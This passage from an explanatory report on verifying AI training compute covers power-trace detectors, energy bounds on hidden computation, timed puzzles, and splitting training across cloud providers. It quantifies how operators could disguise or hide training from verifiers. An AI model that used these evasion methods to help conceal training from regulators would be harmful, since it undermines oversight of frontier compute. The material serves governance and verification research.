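A large run lasts far longer than five minutes, so the verifier can accumulate evidence. For each window, Kimpson and colleagues calculated *p*, the probability that a compliant site would score at least as high, and converted it to a factor of 1/(2√*p*). They multiplied these factors over the day and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A window with *p* = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, one with *p* = 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one with *p* = 1 halves it. At a compliant site the factors average 1, so if the windows are independent, the chance of ever raising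 a false alarm is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days at compliant sites, the test raised three false alarms.

The test caught every run that used the higher-overhead disguise within six hours. Against the stronger disguise, which had less overhead, it caught 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Monitoring for longer would catch few of the rest. In 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so this test would probably never catch them. Whether the test missed a run also depended on the run's rhythm, and an operator that could choose a favourable rhythm might evade detection more often than the 13% average.

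All these figures depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real site. Its training half uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half themselves and had no power traces to check it against. If real inference is more rhythmic than simulated inference, the false-alarm rate will be higher. In a related test, they simulated five jobs that did not train a model, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals, and classifiers labelled at least 97% of the traces from each as training. Batteries between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the rhythm, and a site may have them anyway to protect the electricity grid. The verifier would then have to put a meter on the chips' side of the batteries or on the batteries themselves.

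### The price of hiding

In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, evasion cut throughput by 28–69%, so the same training would take roughly 40–225% more chip time. In the other study, the strongest disguise against the site meter took 93% more computing. A run that would have occupied 10,000 chips for 100 days would then need about 19,300 chips for the same 100 days, or 193 days on the original 10,000 chips.

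The researchers tried only a few disguises. An operator would look for the one that works with the least overhead, which could be lower than any they measured. The 93% figure comes from a very small model, and the overhead for a frontier model is unknown.

High evasion costs also deter only some operators. A post on the forum LessWrong, *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, argues that a detector open to both sides must rely on making evasion physically expensive. It suggests keeping only the timing of measurements secret, but adds that actors preparing for catastrophic misuse "can pay and they can wait", and that expense alone may not stop them.

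### Training that discards its results

Kimpson included runs in which the chip did all the arithmetic of training and then discarded every update, so the weights never changed. These runs were not training by the definition used here. The signature check flagged every window of them, as it did for real training.

That result alone would prove little, because the check should flag anything undeclared. But a detector designed to recognise training would face the same difficulty. The forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer calculations all draw current, and whether the software keeps the final result hardly changes the electricity used. Even Gargiulo and Kulp's rule for spotting the update responds to the calculation, which the chip performs either way. Kimpson and colleagues give the general argument. A detector has only the trace to work from, so if two jobs produce traces with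 the same distribution, any detector will flag them equally often, however fast it samples.

An external sensor makes the evidence much harder to forge, but the evidence still shows only a pattern of work. It doesn't show whether the weights changed, as they must for the model to learn. Program hashes had the same limit in the earlier example of a learning rate of zero.

An operator has no reason to use discarded updates as a disguise, since they look like the activity it wants to hide. But after an alarm, the operator could claim that the flagged job was a speed test whose results it threw away, and the current trace could not disprove this. Two weight snapshots from the job could, because their hashes would match only if the weights had stayed the same.

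### "Is this training?" and "Is this what was declared?"

The classifiers detect training, while the signature monitor checks whether the chip is running the declared work. When Kimpson's chip ran undeclared non-AI work, the signature monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time and the classifier never raised an alarm, and both were correct. The signature monitor's alarms would reveal a breach if an agreement required the operator to declare all its work, but they would be false alarms if the agreement banned only training.

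Physical evidence is better suited to checking whether the jobs run were the ones declared than to recognising training in general. The verifier needs recordings of only a limited number of jobs, whereas recognising training in general means anticipating every way to do it. Discarded updates also no longer matter, because an undeclared job breaks the rule even if the model learned nothing.

In return, operators must accept more intrusion by declaring everything and letting the verifier record each job, probably again whenever the software changes. As with a short list of permitted programs, the burden would fall mainly on research laboratories, because their new programs would constantly set off alarms. Some of those alarms would come from honest mistakes or unplanned changes. Kimpson therefore likens an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not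 establish a violation.

A trace that matches the declaration is weaker evidence than one that differs from it, because a match shows only that the chip did something that looked like the declared job. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that an operator could fit a job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature, but leave open how practical this would be.

Both questions become harder to answer if the agreement permits training below a threshold. The reference must then include training jobs, and an oversized run may resemble a permitted one. A site meter has the same difficulty, because permitted training also produces a rhythm in the power draw. The verifier then has to establish how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by Kimpson and colleagues, found that total energy use only weakly limits that amount when the operator wants to mislead.

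## How much undeclared computation a record leaves room for

If a verifier knew exactly how many operations a chip had performed, it could subtract the operations the declared jobs needed, and the remainder would be covert compute. In the hour described earlier, the chip performed 1.44×10¹⁸ operations. If the declared jobs needed 1.2×10¹⁸, the operator would have to explain the remaining 2.4×10¹⁷.

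It is hard to tell how many operations a declared job needed. For example, repeating the forward pass to save memory adds a third to the arithmetic of training but doesn't change the resulting weights, so a matching re-run doesn't show whether the operator's chips repeated the pass. An operator with enough memory could declare the repetition, skip it, and use a quarter of the declared operations for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could forbid such repetition, though this would make training substantially less efficient.

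Today's chips also lack an operation count that the operator can't forge. Baker and colleagues describe a cruder method: the verifier uses electricity meters to count the hours each chip was running and multiplies by an assumed speed. Training commonly runs at about half of a chip's theoretical maximum speed. If the verifier assumes 40% and the operator reaches 50%, a fifth of the operations go uncounted. If the verifier assumes 60%, an honest operator running at 50% appears to be hiding a sixth of the estimated total. Baker and colleagues propose estimating the best speed achievable in practice and, if necessary, helping operators reach it.

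The same record may also be consistent with different amounts of work, depending on which server did which job. Suppose one server could do either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B in a day, and a second server could do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could declare 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but actually do 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second, hiding half of its work. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier reject declarations that match jobs to servers so inefficiently.

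### Energy as a limit

Energy provides a more direct check, because every operation uses some. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computation remains possible when the verifier has a perfect reading of a chip's total energy use. They assume that the operator ran the declared work and can't tamper with the meter, but controls everything else. The verifier has to confirm separately that the declared work ran, for example by re-running part of it.

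Let *D* be the number of declared operations and *U* the number of undeclared ones. Each declared operation uses energy *a* and each undeclared one uses *c*. The chip also uses some energy *O* that doesn't depend on how much it computes, for example through leakage and cooling. The total is

*E* = *aD* + *cU* + *O*.

The meter shows only *E*. The verifier knows *D* from the declaration, but knows *a* and *O* only within ranges. An honest operator might have used as much as *a*ₘₐₓ*D* + *O*ₘₐₓ, so the verifier can raise an alarm only above that total. Hidden work goes unnoticed as long as *aD* + *cU* + *O* is no greater, which means

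*U* ≤ [(*a*ₘₐₓ − *a*)*D* + (*O*ₘₐₓ − *O*)] / *c*.

The operator can hide the most when *a*, *O* and *c* are all as low as possible. Now let *M* be the number of operations the chip could perform in the same period at full speed, using the same number format as the declared work. Let *h* = *D*/*M* be the share of this capacity that the declared work takes up. Dividing by *M* gives the energy limit

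*U*/*M* ≤ *sh* + *b*,

where *s* = (*a*ₘₐₓ − *a*ₘᵢₙ)/*c*ₘᵢₙ and *b* = (*O*ₘₐₓ − *O*ₘᵢₙ)/(*c*ₘᵢₙ*M*). This limit rises with *h*, because more declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy it should have used.

The hidden work must also fit on the chip. Declared work takes up at least a share *h* of the time, which leaves 1 − *h*. If the hidden work uses a number format that runs *γ* times as fast, the capacity limit is

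*U*/*M* ≤ (1 − *h*)*γ*.

β is the smaller of these two limits. It is the largest amount of hidden computation that the energy reading can't exclude, as a share of the machine's capacity. The operator chooses how much work to declare, so the verifier has to plan for the worst value of *h*. Because one limit rises with *h* and the other falls, the worst case is where they cross:

*sh* + *b* = (1 − *h*)*γ*, so *h*\* = (*γ* − *b*)/(*s* + *γ*).

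Putting this value into either limit gives

β\* = *γ*(*s* + *b*)/(*s* + *γ*).

### Measurements on an A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on an NVIDIA A100, using a matrix multiplication whose operation count they could calculate exactly. Energy per operation depended mainly on the number format, because arithmetic on 32-bit numbers switches far more circuitry than arithmetic on 8-bit whole numbers.

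| Property of the work | Ratio of highest to lowest energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 |
| Data values | 1.88 |
| Where the data sit in memory | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 (estimated, not measured) |

Data values matter because a circuit uses energy when it switches between 0 and 1. Multiplying ordinary, varied data causes much more switching than multiplying zeros over and over. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) found that an A100's power could vary by up to 67% when only the values in the matrices changed.

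With no restriction on the number format, an operation used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, which narrows the range to 1.10–2.19 picojoules. Overhead varied from 62.9 watts on a chip that had not yet started a program to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Allowing for meter error widens this range to 41.2 watts.

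They added increasing amounts of hidden work to a fixed ten-second period and measured how much the energy use rose. The kind of work that used the least energy, multiplying zeros in 8-bit format, added at least 0.51 picojoules per operation. Dividing the total energy by the number of operations would overstate the energy used by the hidden work, because the total includes standby power that the chip draws anyway.

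An A100 can perform 3.12×10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit format and twice as many in 8-bit format, so *γ* = 2. The other two values are *s* = (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 ≈ 2.14 and *b* = 41.2/(0.51×10⁻¹² × 3.12×10¹⁴) ≈ 0.26. The worst case is therefore

β\* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16,

when declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. In one hour, the operator would declare about 4.7×10¹⁷ operations. Uncertainty about their cost amounts to 515,000 joules, and uncertainty about overhead to another 148,000. Together these would pay for 1.3×10¹⁸ hidden operations, nearly three times the declared number.

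β can exceed one because it measures hidden work against the chip's capacity in the declared format. In the remaining 58% of the hour, the chip can do as many 8-bit operations as it could do 16-bit operations in 1.16 hours. An energy meter alone therefore can't rule out that the chip did more hidden operations than a full hour in the declared format would allow.

The figure could be too high, because it assumes a single run can combine the least demanding declared work, the lowest overhead and the least demanding hidden work. It also uses the manufacturer's peak speeds. With the speeds Kimpson and colleagues achieved, *γ* falls to 1.25 and β\* to 0.91.

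The figure could also be too low. The researchers were not allowed to set the chip's clock speed, which stayed within about 3% of one value, whereas a real operator could choose a slower clock and use less energy per operation. A meter on a real power supply would also register losses in cooling and power conversion, which widen the range of overhead.

Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from the chip's own counter, which is reasonable in a laboratory but risky in an inspection. Yang and Adámek (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, found that the built-in power sensor on the A100 and H100 samples only 25% of the running time and misses what the chip does in the rest. Whether the energy counter has the same gap is undocumented. Kimpson's team kept the work steady during each measurement to reduce the risk, but an operator would have no reason to do so. A power reading with a valid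 signature can therefore still be wrong, which is another argument for an external meter.

### The matched-energy test

To measure how much work an operator could hide, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of ten-second runs on another A100. In the honest run, the chip did some declared 16-bit work on data that took a lot of energy to process, then sat idle. In the cheating run, it did the same number of declared operations on data that took less energy to process, and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. They counted the hidden work as undetected if the cheating run's total energy stayed within three standard deviations of the honest average.

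| Declared work, as a share of capacity | Hidden work that passed, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 |
| 15% | 0.29 |
| 21.6% | 0.41 |

In the 10% case, the honest and cheating runs differed by only 0.9% in energy use. The 0.41 result passed by a similarly small margin, with the highest-energy cheating run 0.86% below the alarm level.

For an A100 whose declared format the verifier has checked, β\* therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. The test stopped well short of 1.16 partly because the chip ran below its published speed, so once declared work exceeded about 24%, too little time remained for hidden work to use up the saved energy. A verifier that considers time as well as energy can therefore set a tighter limit.

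The test shows that an operator can hide operations, but not that it can hide useful ones. The hidden operations used 0.54 picojoules each, about the same as multiplying zeros. When Kimpson and colleagues ran one layer of a real language model in 8-bit format on real text, each operation used 2.54 or 3.21 picojoules, depending on the set-up. At 2.54 picojoules per operation, the energy that ran 0.41 of a machine's worth of hidden operations in the test would run only about 0.09 of a machine's worth.

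### Narrowing the limit

A verifier would normally have more than an energy total. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how far β\* falls as the verifier learns more or assumes more about the operator. Each row in this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added condition | β\* | Available today? |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran, in the declared 16-bit format | 1.16 | Partly, if the operator allows meters and re-runs |
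| The verifier re-runs the declared work and knows the operator's clock speed | 0.34 | No, because it can't reliably learn the clock speed |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in the tested language-model layer | 0.071 | No, this is an assumption about the operator |
| The chip was in its working state throughout | 0.059 | A reasonable inference, but only useful with the rest |

The first condition is the closest to being practical. Power meters are ordinary equipment, and the re-run tests described earlier can already expose a model that the operator has secretly compressed to 4 bits. But Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around external sensors until much more work is done on the sensors, their tamper-proofing and the analysis.

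By re-running the declared work, the verifier learns what data it used and how much energy it takes. This greatly reduces the uncertainty in *a*, because the operator can no longer process data that takes little energy and claim the allowance for data that takes more. Some uncertainty remains because the verifier's chips differ from the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, which makes *s* about 0.1 and β\* 0.34.

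That assumption has only modest support. Their measurements on four A100s agreed to within 2–3%, but they didn't test other chip models, firmware or cooling. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022) collected over 18,800 hours of GPU data at five large computing centres and concluded in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* that designers of future systems need to plan for variability. If the difference is 0.2 picojoules, as it might be between manufacturers, β\* is about 0.54.

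The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from raising the assumed energy of a hidden operation from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules, the lower end of the range for the language-model layer. Ignoring multiplications by zero makes sense, since they achieve nothing. But other useful work might use less energy per operation than this layer, and the measurements didn't include a training step. The verifier also can't check how much energy the hidden work uses, because the operator never declares that work.

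The last condition excludes the low overhead of a chip that hasn't started a program, since it requires the chip to be computing throughout the period. This narrows the overhead range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the resulting β\* of 0.059, and a trusted on-site measurement of overhead would halve β\* to 0.030.

Kimpson and colleagues also calculated β\* assuming that hidden training would use 16-bit numbers, which reduces it from 1.16 to 0.66 without re-runs and from 0.34 to 0.23 with them. They justify this assumption by arguing that nobody could train a frontier model in 8-bit whole numbers, which is plausible for the A100. The assumption is weaker for newer chips because, given the 4-bit training described earlier, an operator might well train in a faster format than it declares.

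### Why the clock speed matters

Re-running the work helps little if the verifier doesn't know the operator's clock speed. A faster clock increases the energy per operation only because it requires a higher supply voltage, and the energy needed to switch a circuit is proportional to the square of that voltage. Voltage on a modern chip can typically vary by about 10% either way, so the energy used by the same operation can vary by a factor of (1.1/0.9)² ≈ 1.5.

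Suppose a declared operation uses 2.19 picojoules at the highest voltage and about 1.46 at the lowest. The verifier's re-run gives the energy use at the verifier's own clock speed, but the operator could have worked anywhere in that range. The uncertainty is then 0.73 picojoules instead of 0.05, *s* is about 1.43, and the formula gives β\* ≈ 0.98. Kimpson and colleagues likewise conclude that, when the clock speed is unknown, β\* stays near 1 and re-running adds almost nothing to a check of the number format.

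They suggest three ways to learn the speed. The chip could sign its own clock readings, the data centre could lock its clocks under an agreed policy, or an antenna near the servers could pick up the radio signal that a circuit emits at its switching frequency. They consider none of these ready for use. The antenna would be the most attractive if it worked, because it wouldn't rely on the operator's hardware.

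The energy total also doesn't show when the chip used the energy. In the calculation, an operator can freely vary the energy per operation from moment to moment, so timing adds no information about the number of operations. Real chips can't change power so freely. Kimpson's signature monitor and Kimpson and colleagues' simulated site meter both rely on timing, so an operator who matched the total energy might still fail either test. Nobody has tried the matched-energy runs against them.

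### What a small share means at a large site

Even the lowest result in the table leaves room for a great deal of computation at a large site. If a company has 100,000 A100s and β\* is 0.059 for each, the hidden capacity equals that of 5,900 chips working at full speed, or about 1.6×10²³ operations a day. That is enough to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 63 days. With 1,000 A100s and the same β\*, it would take more than 17 years.

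This calculation assumes that the chips are identical and that each has the worst-case amount of declared work. Kimpson and colleagues don't give a limit for a whole site, because the operator can choose how to spread the declared work over the chips and which number format each chip uses. But the percentage doesn't shrink as chips are added, so a verifier needs a much smaller β at a large site than at a small one to rule out the same training run.

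### Timed puzzles

A verifier can also test directly whether a chip has spare capacity. Monfared and colleagues send the chip a puzzle and time the answer. If the chip is busy with other work, the puzzle must share the chip's circuits or memory with that work, and the answer comes late. The method needs no trusted firmware, counter or sensor.

They tested three puzzles that measure computing capacity. In the simplest, the chip must find an input whose hash falls below a target value, which it can do only by trial and error. The verifier includes a new random number each time so that the operator can't prepare answers in advance. On an NVIDIA T4, a small data-centre GPU, answers took longer when the chip was also running a language model that used 2 GB of memory, and longer still with one that used 9 GB.

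Luck strongly affects how long each search takes. The solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so an average over *n* puzzles has a relative error of about 1/√*n*. With 20 puzzles the error is 22%. If a hidden job slows the search by 10%, the verifier needs to average over about 400 puzzles for the slowdown to be twice the error.

Solving times vary much less for Monfared and colleagues' second puzzle. The chip repeatedly squares a large number, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Each squaring depends on the previous result, so extra processors can't speed up the chain. However, this puzzle uses the chip's general arithmetic units, while most AI work runs on the tensor units.

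To test the tensor units, the researchers replaced the trial-and-error hashing with multiplying two matrices, *A* and *B*, each with 32,768 rows and columns. The chip must keep trying new pairs until a hash whose input includes the product falls below a target. On an H100, running a larger language model at the same time delayed the answers more.

The verifier can check a product *C* without repeating the multiplication. It picks a random list of zeros and ones, *r*, and tests whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. This takes roughly *n*² operations instead of *n*³ for matrices with *n* rows. A wrong product passes each test with probability at most 1/2, so it passes five with probability at most 1/32. In ordinary GPU arithmetic the verifier must allow for rounding errors, as with re-runs of training.

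### A test of memory

The fourth probe checks what is in the chip's memory. The verifier fills a large part of the memory with random data, which the operator can't compress. At unpredictable moments, the verifier asks for a hash that requires the chip to read the data in a scattered order. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for something else, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection.

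With 60 GB of test data on an H100, the two sets of response times differed by more than 350 milliseconds and were easy to tell apart. A language model with 72 billion parameters didn't fit beside the test data, so some of the data moved to the host and the responses came late. But an H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a hidden job that needs less than about 20 GB could run without displacing any test data.

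Monfared and colleagues measured how each probe affected performance and resource use over ten minutes while a language model was running. The three computing puzzles, which ran continuously, increased power use, took up memory and noticeably reduced the amount of text the model produced. The memory test ran at random intervals of up to two minutes and had almost no effect on power use or speed. Its main drawback is the amount of memory it needs. An operator whose declared model needs most of the chip's memory can't set aside 60 GB for test data, so this probe suits idle or lightly loaded chips best.

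### A busy chip is not an identified workload

A late answer shows that something was competing with the puzzle, but not what it was. The competing jobs in these experiments were language models running inference, and Monfared and colleagues didn't compare them with training. A surge in customer requests, a hidden training run and a weather simulation could all cause the same delay.

The probes are most informative when the operator declares that a chip is idle. Quick answers then show that no large job was competing for the same circuits at that moment, and late answers contradict the declaration. If the operator declares that the chip is serving customers, the verifier has to know how much delay that work should cause, and the delay changes with demand. Monfared and colleagues set no alarm thresholds and measured no error rates, so it is unclear how small a hidden job the verifier could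 detect.

Puzzles could also use up the capacity they measure. If they occupied a share *p* of the chip's time, the capacity limit on hidden work would fall from (1 − *h*)*γ* to (1 − *h* − *p*)*γ*. In the worst case for the A100, puzzles that filled the remaining 58% of the time would leave no room for hidden work. They would also waste a lot of electricity, and the verifier would have to be sure that the monitored chip itself was solving them.

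Monfared and colleagues can't fully guarantee that the chip given a puzzle is the one that solves it. They propose identifying the chip's model from its characteristic rounding errors, which would expose an operator that sent the puzzle to a different kind of processor. But two chips of the same model produce the same errors, so an operator could have one H100 solve a puzzle meant for another. Sending puzzles to every known chip at once would prevent this within a monitored site, unless the operator also had H100s that the verifier didn't know about.

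## Dividing a training project among chips, owners and stages

A verifier could recognise every job correctly and still overlook a large training project. If the operator spreads the project over many accounts, sites or kinds of job, each record can be accurate and correctly labelled without showing the project's full size. The verifier then has to work out which records belong together.

Most of the evidence on divided training comes from cost models and public training runs. The organisers of those runs had no reason to hide anything, so their results show what divided training can achieve but not how well a verifier could detect it.

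### One run, twenty providers

Suppose a developer divides a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the revoked US order, equally among 20 cloud providers. Each provider's chips perform 5×10²⁴ operations, half the EU threshold. At the rate in the earlier example, that share occupies about 1,450 chips for 100 days. Each provider can truthfully report a single medium-sized training job.

Dividing a training project among compute providers so that each part is too small to report is called compute structuring, after the similar practice of breaking up bank transfers. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) distinguish sequential from parallel splits. In a sequential split, each provider continues training from the weights that the previous one produced. In a parallel split, all the providers train copies of the model at the same time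 and combine their updates at intervals.

The sequential split is technically easy but slow. With 1,450 chips at each provider, 20 turns of 100 days take five and a half years. Seferis and Fist assume a developer would accept at most about 18 months. To finish in that time, whichever provider had the current turn would need about 5,300 chips.

Holding several accounts is not suspicious in itself. Copenhagen Economics (2025) reported that more than 100 companies provide computing for generative AI and that buyers often use several of them.

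### Adding up one customer's jobs

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies keep records for regulators and help verify compliance. Seferis and Fist build on this proposal with a two-step method. The provider first sorts each job by three figures that it can measure without reading the customer's code or data: total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between servers. A job counts as training if the customer declares it as such or if all three figures exceed set limits. If only one or two do, it counts as potential training. For a rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest limiting a single job's total to 10²⁴, which all 20 pieces in the example would exceed.

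In the second step, software takes one customer's flagged jobs and adds up those that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. It recommends an inspection if the total reaches the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years. Performing 10²⁶ operations in three years takes about 1.1×10¹⁸ operations a second. One piece of the example runs at roughly half that speed, and the 20 pieces together run at 11 times that speed. The software would therefore recommend an inspection long before the project ended, provided it could identify all 20 jobs as the same customer's.

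The method also relies on each provider to sort its own jobs correctly. Rahman and Tajdari warn that the defence fails if customers can disguise training as something else. Seferis and Fist argued earlier that a customer can disguise training only by adding other work, which doesn't reduce the operations, speed or bandwidth that the training needs.

That argument protects the first step, but it leads to many false flags. A thousand chips serving customers for 29 days also perform 10²⁴ operations, so a large inference service counts as potential training. The verifier must then decide which flagged jobs are training, which requires the kind of classifier that Rahman and Tajdari tested, with the error rates they found. Seferis and Fist think a few unnecessary inspections are acceptable because only a few companies can afford frontier training, but many more can afford a thousand chips for a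 month. Seferis and Fist defend the method by going through possible evasions, and did not test it on real or simulated records.

### Finding the owner behind the accounts

If the 20 accounts are in different names, the software treats them as 20 separate customers and doesn't add them together. Linking them starts with "know your customer" checks, which banks use against money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes making each provider responsible for noticing when one organisation poses as several customers, and suggests that providers share information to find buyers who spread their purchases among them. Cloud companies already collect names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses and device identifiers, according to Seferis and Fist. Two accounts in different names may share one of the other details.

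Some of this may become law for other reasons. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes RASA, a US bill that would extend export controls to the remote use of chips. Regulations under the bill would require cloud companies to verify that their buyers and end users are unrestricted or have a licence.

Seferis and Fist propose that providers report large jobs under customer identifiers instead of legal names. This works only if every provider uses the same identifier for the same owner, so some institution would have to keep the list that connects identifiers to names. Even without names, a shared register would show how much computing each large customer buys and when, which might let a competitor guess that a new model was coming. Small customers would not appear in the register because their jobs fall below the reporting limit.

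Seferis and Fist also expect sharing to be manageable because fewer than ten providers could host frontier training. Structuring weakens that assumption. A provider needs only about 1,450 chips to host one piece of the example, so sharing would have to include companies too small to host the whole run. If one of them, perhaps in another country, did not take part, its piece would be missing from the total.

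Identity checks help less when companies with different owners train one model together. If the chips log weight snapshots, as in Shavit's design, a verifier can use the weights to link the companies' jobs. In a sequential split, the second provider's job starts from partly trained weights, so its transcript has to begin with them. The verifier could accept only transcripts that start from random weights or from a model that has its own transcript, and add up the operations across the linked transcripts.

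Such a rule would also apply to ordinary fine-tuning, in which a company trains a finished model further. Thousands of unrelated companies may start from the same published model, so shared starting weights don't prove a shared project. An agreement would need a separate limit for fine-tuning. The proposal by Scher and colleagues sets it at 10²³ operations, compared with 10²⁴ for training from scratch.

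### Why distant chips have to exchange updates

The parallel split is faster, but the copies of the model have to communicate. Each copy trains on different data, so its weights move in a slightly different direction. If the copies never exchange updates, the result is 20 models that have each had a twentieth of the training.

In a conventional run of the earlier 10-billion-parameter model, each participant sends about 40 gigabytes after every batch. This takes 0.8 seconds over a data-centre link of 400 gigabits a second, and 53 minutes over a broadband connection of 100 megabits a second. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts an ordinary training step in a data centre at under a second, so chips connected by broadband would be idle almost all the time.

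Low-communication methods reduce the traffic by having each site train alone for many steps, then compress and send only the total change in its weights. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each site trained for 30 steps between exchanges and sent only one value in 64. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to mark its position, instead of the usual 32 bits. Compression therefore reduced the traffic by a factor of 64 × 32/14, or about 146, and exchanging only every 30 steps brought the total reduction to a factor of about 4,400. The sites store whatever they leave out and add it to a later update, so little of the information is permanently lost.

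The sites can't train alone indefinitely, because copies that go too long without an exchange drift apart, and the average of two good models can be worse than either. Rahman (2026) finds in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that averaging over many copies is usually the largest source of lost efficiency, and that the loss is smaller for larger models.

### Public runs over the internet

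*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two arrangements that people often confuse. Distributed training uses several distant sites under one coordinator, while decentralised training pools chips from many contributors without a central coordinator. With decentralised training, a verifier may have no common owner to find.

The best-documented runs over ordinary internet connections are still small compared with the thresholds. The operation counts here assume 6 operations per parameter per token.

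| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10²² |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6×10²² |

Covenant-72B, the largest, used about a twentieth of the computation set as the EU threshold. Each participant contributed at least eight B200 GPUs. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens. It did slightly worse than Llama-2-70B on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models' data and training methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

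Pluralis-8B is smaller but used much weaker hardware. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines took part, most with consumer GPUs. In total, they joined 669 times and left 607 times. For the same computing power, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional run on H100s, and its error stayed close to that of a conventional run.

Large companies already train across sites. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, with roughly 1,500 GPUs in each, at over 96% of the speed it had reached in a single data centre. Each site was about as big as one provider's share in the 20-provider example. The developer in that example might have slower connections between rival clouds, but low-communication methods would make this matter less.

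### The cost of many small sites

An operator could also try to avoid keeping records by making each site too small to need registration. Scher and colleagues propose requiring registration for any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman modelled a developer that stays below this limit at every site, connects the sites at 100 megabits a second and trains for about two years.

| Target, in operations | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent conventional run, in operations |
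|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3×10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4×10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1×10²⁵ |

The targets already allow for the efficiency lost through distance, so the chips would have to perform about 2.5×10²⁶ operations to reach the last one. The final column also allows for the size of the model. Small sites have little memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model on far more text than is efficient. At the largest scale, the developer would spend $3.8 billion on hardware for a model that a conventional run could match with about a fifth of the target computation.

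The highest of these figures are the least certain, because Rahman fitted the model to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated to AI models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The lower thresholds still look easy to cross, since a small company could manage two sites and $1.6 million.

With 20 large clouds, the developer avoids most of these losses, because each site can hold a big model and there are only 20 copies to average. But every piece then leaves a record, so the developer must choose between training less efficiently at unregistered sites and giving the verifier records to link. Rahman proposes making the small sites even less useful by limiting the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed. According to the model, this would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ run by about half and require roughly five times as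 many sites for a model of the same quality.

Ansari reports a broader objection from Mueller, who regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing and thinks governing it would require control over the whole infrastructure. That claim seems too strong for now. Kryś and colleagues point out that the new methods change how developers can arrange their chips but do not reduce the number they need, and someone still has to buy or rent them.

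### Traffic, timing and weights as links

Researchers disagree about whether a verifier could detect a divided training run from its internet traffic. Seferis and Fist think the data exchanges would still be large enough to notice after a thousandfold reduction, and expect them to come at regular intervals. Rahman rates monitoring internet traffic as very ineffective, because encryption hides the contents, a site needs less than 40 megabits a second, and an operator can make the pattern irregular without slowing the training.

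Rahman considers an observer looking for unknown sites among millions of broadband connections, some of which carry more data than the training would. Seferis and Fist instead consider a cloud provider, which knows which customer is sending the data and, in the 20-provider example, that the customer's job is training. They argue that a self-contained training job doesn't need to exchange data with the outside world, so the provider can reasonably ask why this one is doing so.

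The customer may have a legitimate explanation for the traffic, such as backups. With the compression used for Covenant-72B, an update from a 500-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes. One backup of the model's weights, at two bytes each, takes 1,000 gigabytes, and careful developers store backups at another site, so the volume of traffic alone proves little. A connection to a training job at another provider is stronger evidence, but finding one requires comparing both providers' logs. The logs can omit the traffic's contents, but they still reveal which customers communicate with each other. A verifier could also collect this data with network taps.

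Timing is weaker evidence. If copies of the model pause together to exchange updates, their chips' activity would dip at the same times in separate usage records. INTELLECT-1 synchronised once every 38 minutes, according to Kryś and colleagues, who add that developers can lengthen the interval to obscure the pattern. In Pluralis-8B, the chips kept computing during the exchange, so there was no shared pause to find. Start and end dates are easy to compare, but many unrelated jobs will share them.

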